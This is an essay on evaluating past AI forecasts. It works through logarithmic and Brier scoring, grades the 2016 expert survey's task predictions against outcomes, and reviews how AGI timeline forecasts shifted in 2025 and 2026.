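An old forecast can be accurate or not, and reasonable or not given what the forecaster knew. A reasonable forecast can still be careless if the forecaster could easily have found out more.

A forecast in January 2019 that machines would need decades to score 90% on Winograd schemas would have been badly wrong, because a program did it that year. It would have been sensible for someone who knew only about the 2016 contest, in which every program failed. But Trinh and Le had published their language-model method seven months before the forecast, and BERT was already public. An evening's reading would have given the forecaster good reason to doubt that it would take decades.

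A fair judgment of an old forecast depends partly on how much effort it would have taken to get the evidence the forecaster lacked. Anyone could read Baidu's scaling curves after December 2017, but measuring them had taken enormous computing power, so nobody should blame a forecaster for not knowing them in 2016. The trend Dorner found in how much practice Atari programs needed is a harder case, because someone could have worked it out earlier from public scores. Courts face the same difficulty in negligence cases. Roese and Vohs note that in many countries the legal standard is what defendants could reasonably have known when they acted.

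The opposite error is to excuse every forecast because surprises happen. Fischhoff was right that it is unfair to blame people for occasional surprises when information is limited, but a forecaster's probabilities imply how often surprises should occur. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and three of them happen. If the probabilities were right, the chance of at least three happening was only about 0.3%, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck.

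### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and a result into a number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and everything else is negative. Suppose that in 2018 one person gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gave it 1.5%, the middle of Baumann's range of 1–2% for the next ten years.

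| | AGI arrives by 2030 | AGI does not arrive by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 10% | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | ln 0.90 = −0.11 |
| Score for 1.5% | ln 0.015 = −4.20 | ln 0.985 = −0.02 |
| Advantage of saying 1.5% | −1.90 | +0.09 |

The lower forecast gains a little if AGI doesn't arrive and loses about 21 times as much if it does. If the true chance was *q*, the two forecasts have the same expected score when

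*q* × 1.90 = (1 − *q*) × 0.09,

which gives *q* ≈ 4.5%. The lower figure was therefore the better bet only if the true chance was under about 4.5%. The rule also rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

Another common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the break-even point is halfway between the forecasts, at 5.75%. The logarithmic score penalizes mistaken near-certainty more heavily, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens.

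If 2030 passes without AGI, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast will be only 0.985 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, even though many people will say that forecast was right. It would take 26 unrelated questions like this, all ending with no event, to reach a ratio of 10. If AGI does arrive by 2030, the ratio will be 6.7 in favour of the person who said 10%. That is stronger evidence, but the forecast could still have been lucky. A single date for AGI will never be much evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it makes sense to look at smaller predictions that have already come due.

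### The 2016 task predictions

The researchers surveyed in 2016, who collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 particular tasks and several jobs. The dates below are those Grace and colleagues published, rounded to the nearest year.

| Task or job | 50% date | What happened | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not achieved by June 2023 | Too early |
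| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, by most judgments | About right |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not achieved | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved | Too early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 or 2024 | About right |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years too late |
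| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A few driverless trucks in use | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Not achieved | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
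| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not achieved | Not yet due |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026, if people may choose the problems | 33 years too late |

The Putnam date is based on a result from November 2025, when DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best human entrant had scored 90.

AI mastered language, programming and mathematics earlier than researchers expected, but it is late at folding laundry and playing some video games. This fits Moravec's paradox, except for the games. They are probably late because people stopped working on them. AlphaStar had come close in StarCraft by 2019, and DeepMind then moved on to other things. Forecasting when AI will do something therefore partly involves predicting whether anyone will fund the work.

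These results make the same researchers' AGI dates hard to judge, because their errors ran in both directions. The researchers were least accurate about mathematics, which they thought was the hardest intellectual work on the list, and their forecasts for it were too pessimistic by decades. But HLMI also requires machines to do physical tasks, and they were too optimistic about those.

### Disputes over the grades

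The survey looked better in 2023 than it does now. In his June 2023 review, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander found that researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. Only one result, Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range, and he judged their overall record "just right".

Part of the difference comes from when he graded the forecasts. In 2023, a forecast date of 2050 could count as a large error only if AI had already done the task, and the two large errors in mathematics had not happened yet. Anyone who grades a long list partway through will find mostly small errors, because few large ones have had time to appear.

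Alexander also used dates that differ from the published ones. His table gives 2023 for the school essay, which makes the prediction exactly right, but the published date is 2026. For Go with human amounts of practice, it gives mid-2024, which would now count as a failure, but the published date is 2034. He seems to have used the typical answer of respondents who named a year, while Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves. The choice of average, which had a large effect on the 10% dates for HLMI, can therefore also determine whether a prediction counts as correct.

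Wording causes disputes too. The mathematics task included "generating the theorems to prove", but the famous results of 2026 mostly answered questions that people had already posed, so a strict judge could decline to count that task as done. Brooks was just as strict when he refused to count Waymo's taxis because they had remote helpers. It would have been better to set such rules before anyone knew the results, because a judge who knows the outcome can choose a reading that suits one side.

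Researchers answered the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time their forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, AI did nine of the tasks earlier than these respondents expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and did five tasks that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

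AI had already done some of the tasks when the survey asked about them. The program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander considers whether such questions confused respondents, who may have assumed they had misunderstood them. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also badly misjudged the five tasks that no AI had done when the survey went out and that ChatGPT did soon afterwards. For poker, they may also have applied a stricter standard, since Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips and never had to survive a long tournament.

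Even with generous allowances, the 2022 respondents were probably overconfident. If their 10% dates had been well judged, about three of the 32 tasks should have arrived that early, but eight did. These eight mistakes weren't independent, because ChatGPT accounted for five of them, and anyone who failed to expect it was bound to be wrong about all five.

Alexander also compared the two surveys and found that, in the six years between them, the predicted date for the typical task had moved about three years later. The date would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original expectations, and it would have moved six years if they had given the same number of years each time. He suspects that people often pick a wait that sounds cautious, so a task that sounds moderately hard is always five to ten years away, and how good such forecasts look depends on when someone asks.

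Their main forecast, the 50% date for HLMI, hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, when it was still about 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047.

### AGI forecasts in 2025 and 2026

AGI forecasts have changed even faster since then, and not always in the same direction. In a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours tried to explain the swings. OpenAI's first reasoning models had caused great excitement at the start of 2025. Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

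By the end of the year the mood had reversed. Wiblin mentions several reasons:

- Training on mathematics and code had made models better at those subjects, but not at messier jobs such as booking a flight.
- More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies had raised this time enormously from almost nothing, and there were not enough chips to do so again.
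- Reinforcement learning used a great deal of computing for each thing a model learned.
- Models still didn't improve over months in a job as a new employee does.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at about 6%. Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research became fully automatic in 2027.

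Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the AI Futures Project's new forecast, that coding would be fully automated in the early 2030s, with the 2027 date in its earlier scenario. The AI Futures Project complained that several reports had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median of its new one. The median is later than the most likely year if there is a good chance that something will take much longer than expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the group published its scenario.

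In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

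Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They treated this as a sign that the model was wrong, rather than as bad luck, and began looking for the cause. That is the right response when the evidence is so much more probable under another explanation.

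They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler calculations predict that research will be automated between July 2027 and mid-2028, but most of these calculations extend trends that are only months old. METR's estimate also covers one company and has a wide range.

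More sceptical forecasters expect AGI later, but much sooner than they used to. Wiblin says that Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun once thought an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if possible at all, but that by 2025 both thought it was probably about ten years away. Many moderate researchers at the leading companies gave similar dates.

It is too early to settle whether the long timelines of 2018 were right, since a median of 2060 is still 34 years away and the question about 2030 is also open. But these newer forecasts suggest how the 2018 ones may score. Even someone who thinks AGI is ten years away and needs four breakthroughs in sequence should give it about an 11% chance within five years. That is well above 4.5%, the probability at which forecasts of 10% and 1.5% have the same expected score, so by today's estimates the 10% forecast was better.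 The margin is smaller if AGI must also do nearly all physical work.

That comparison uses evidence that nobody had in 2018, so it bears on accuracy, not on whether the lower forecast was reasonable. It also depends on current opinion, which has been a poor guide. After GPT-3, forecasters on Metaculus brought one AGI date forward by about 20 years, then pushed it back by 15, a change for which Alexander could find no reason, and later brought it forward again. Someone who judged the sceptics of 2018 by the latest forecasts would have been harsh in early 2025, kinder that December and harsh again in November 2026, although the evidence available in 2018 had not changed.
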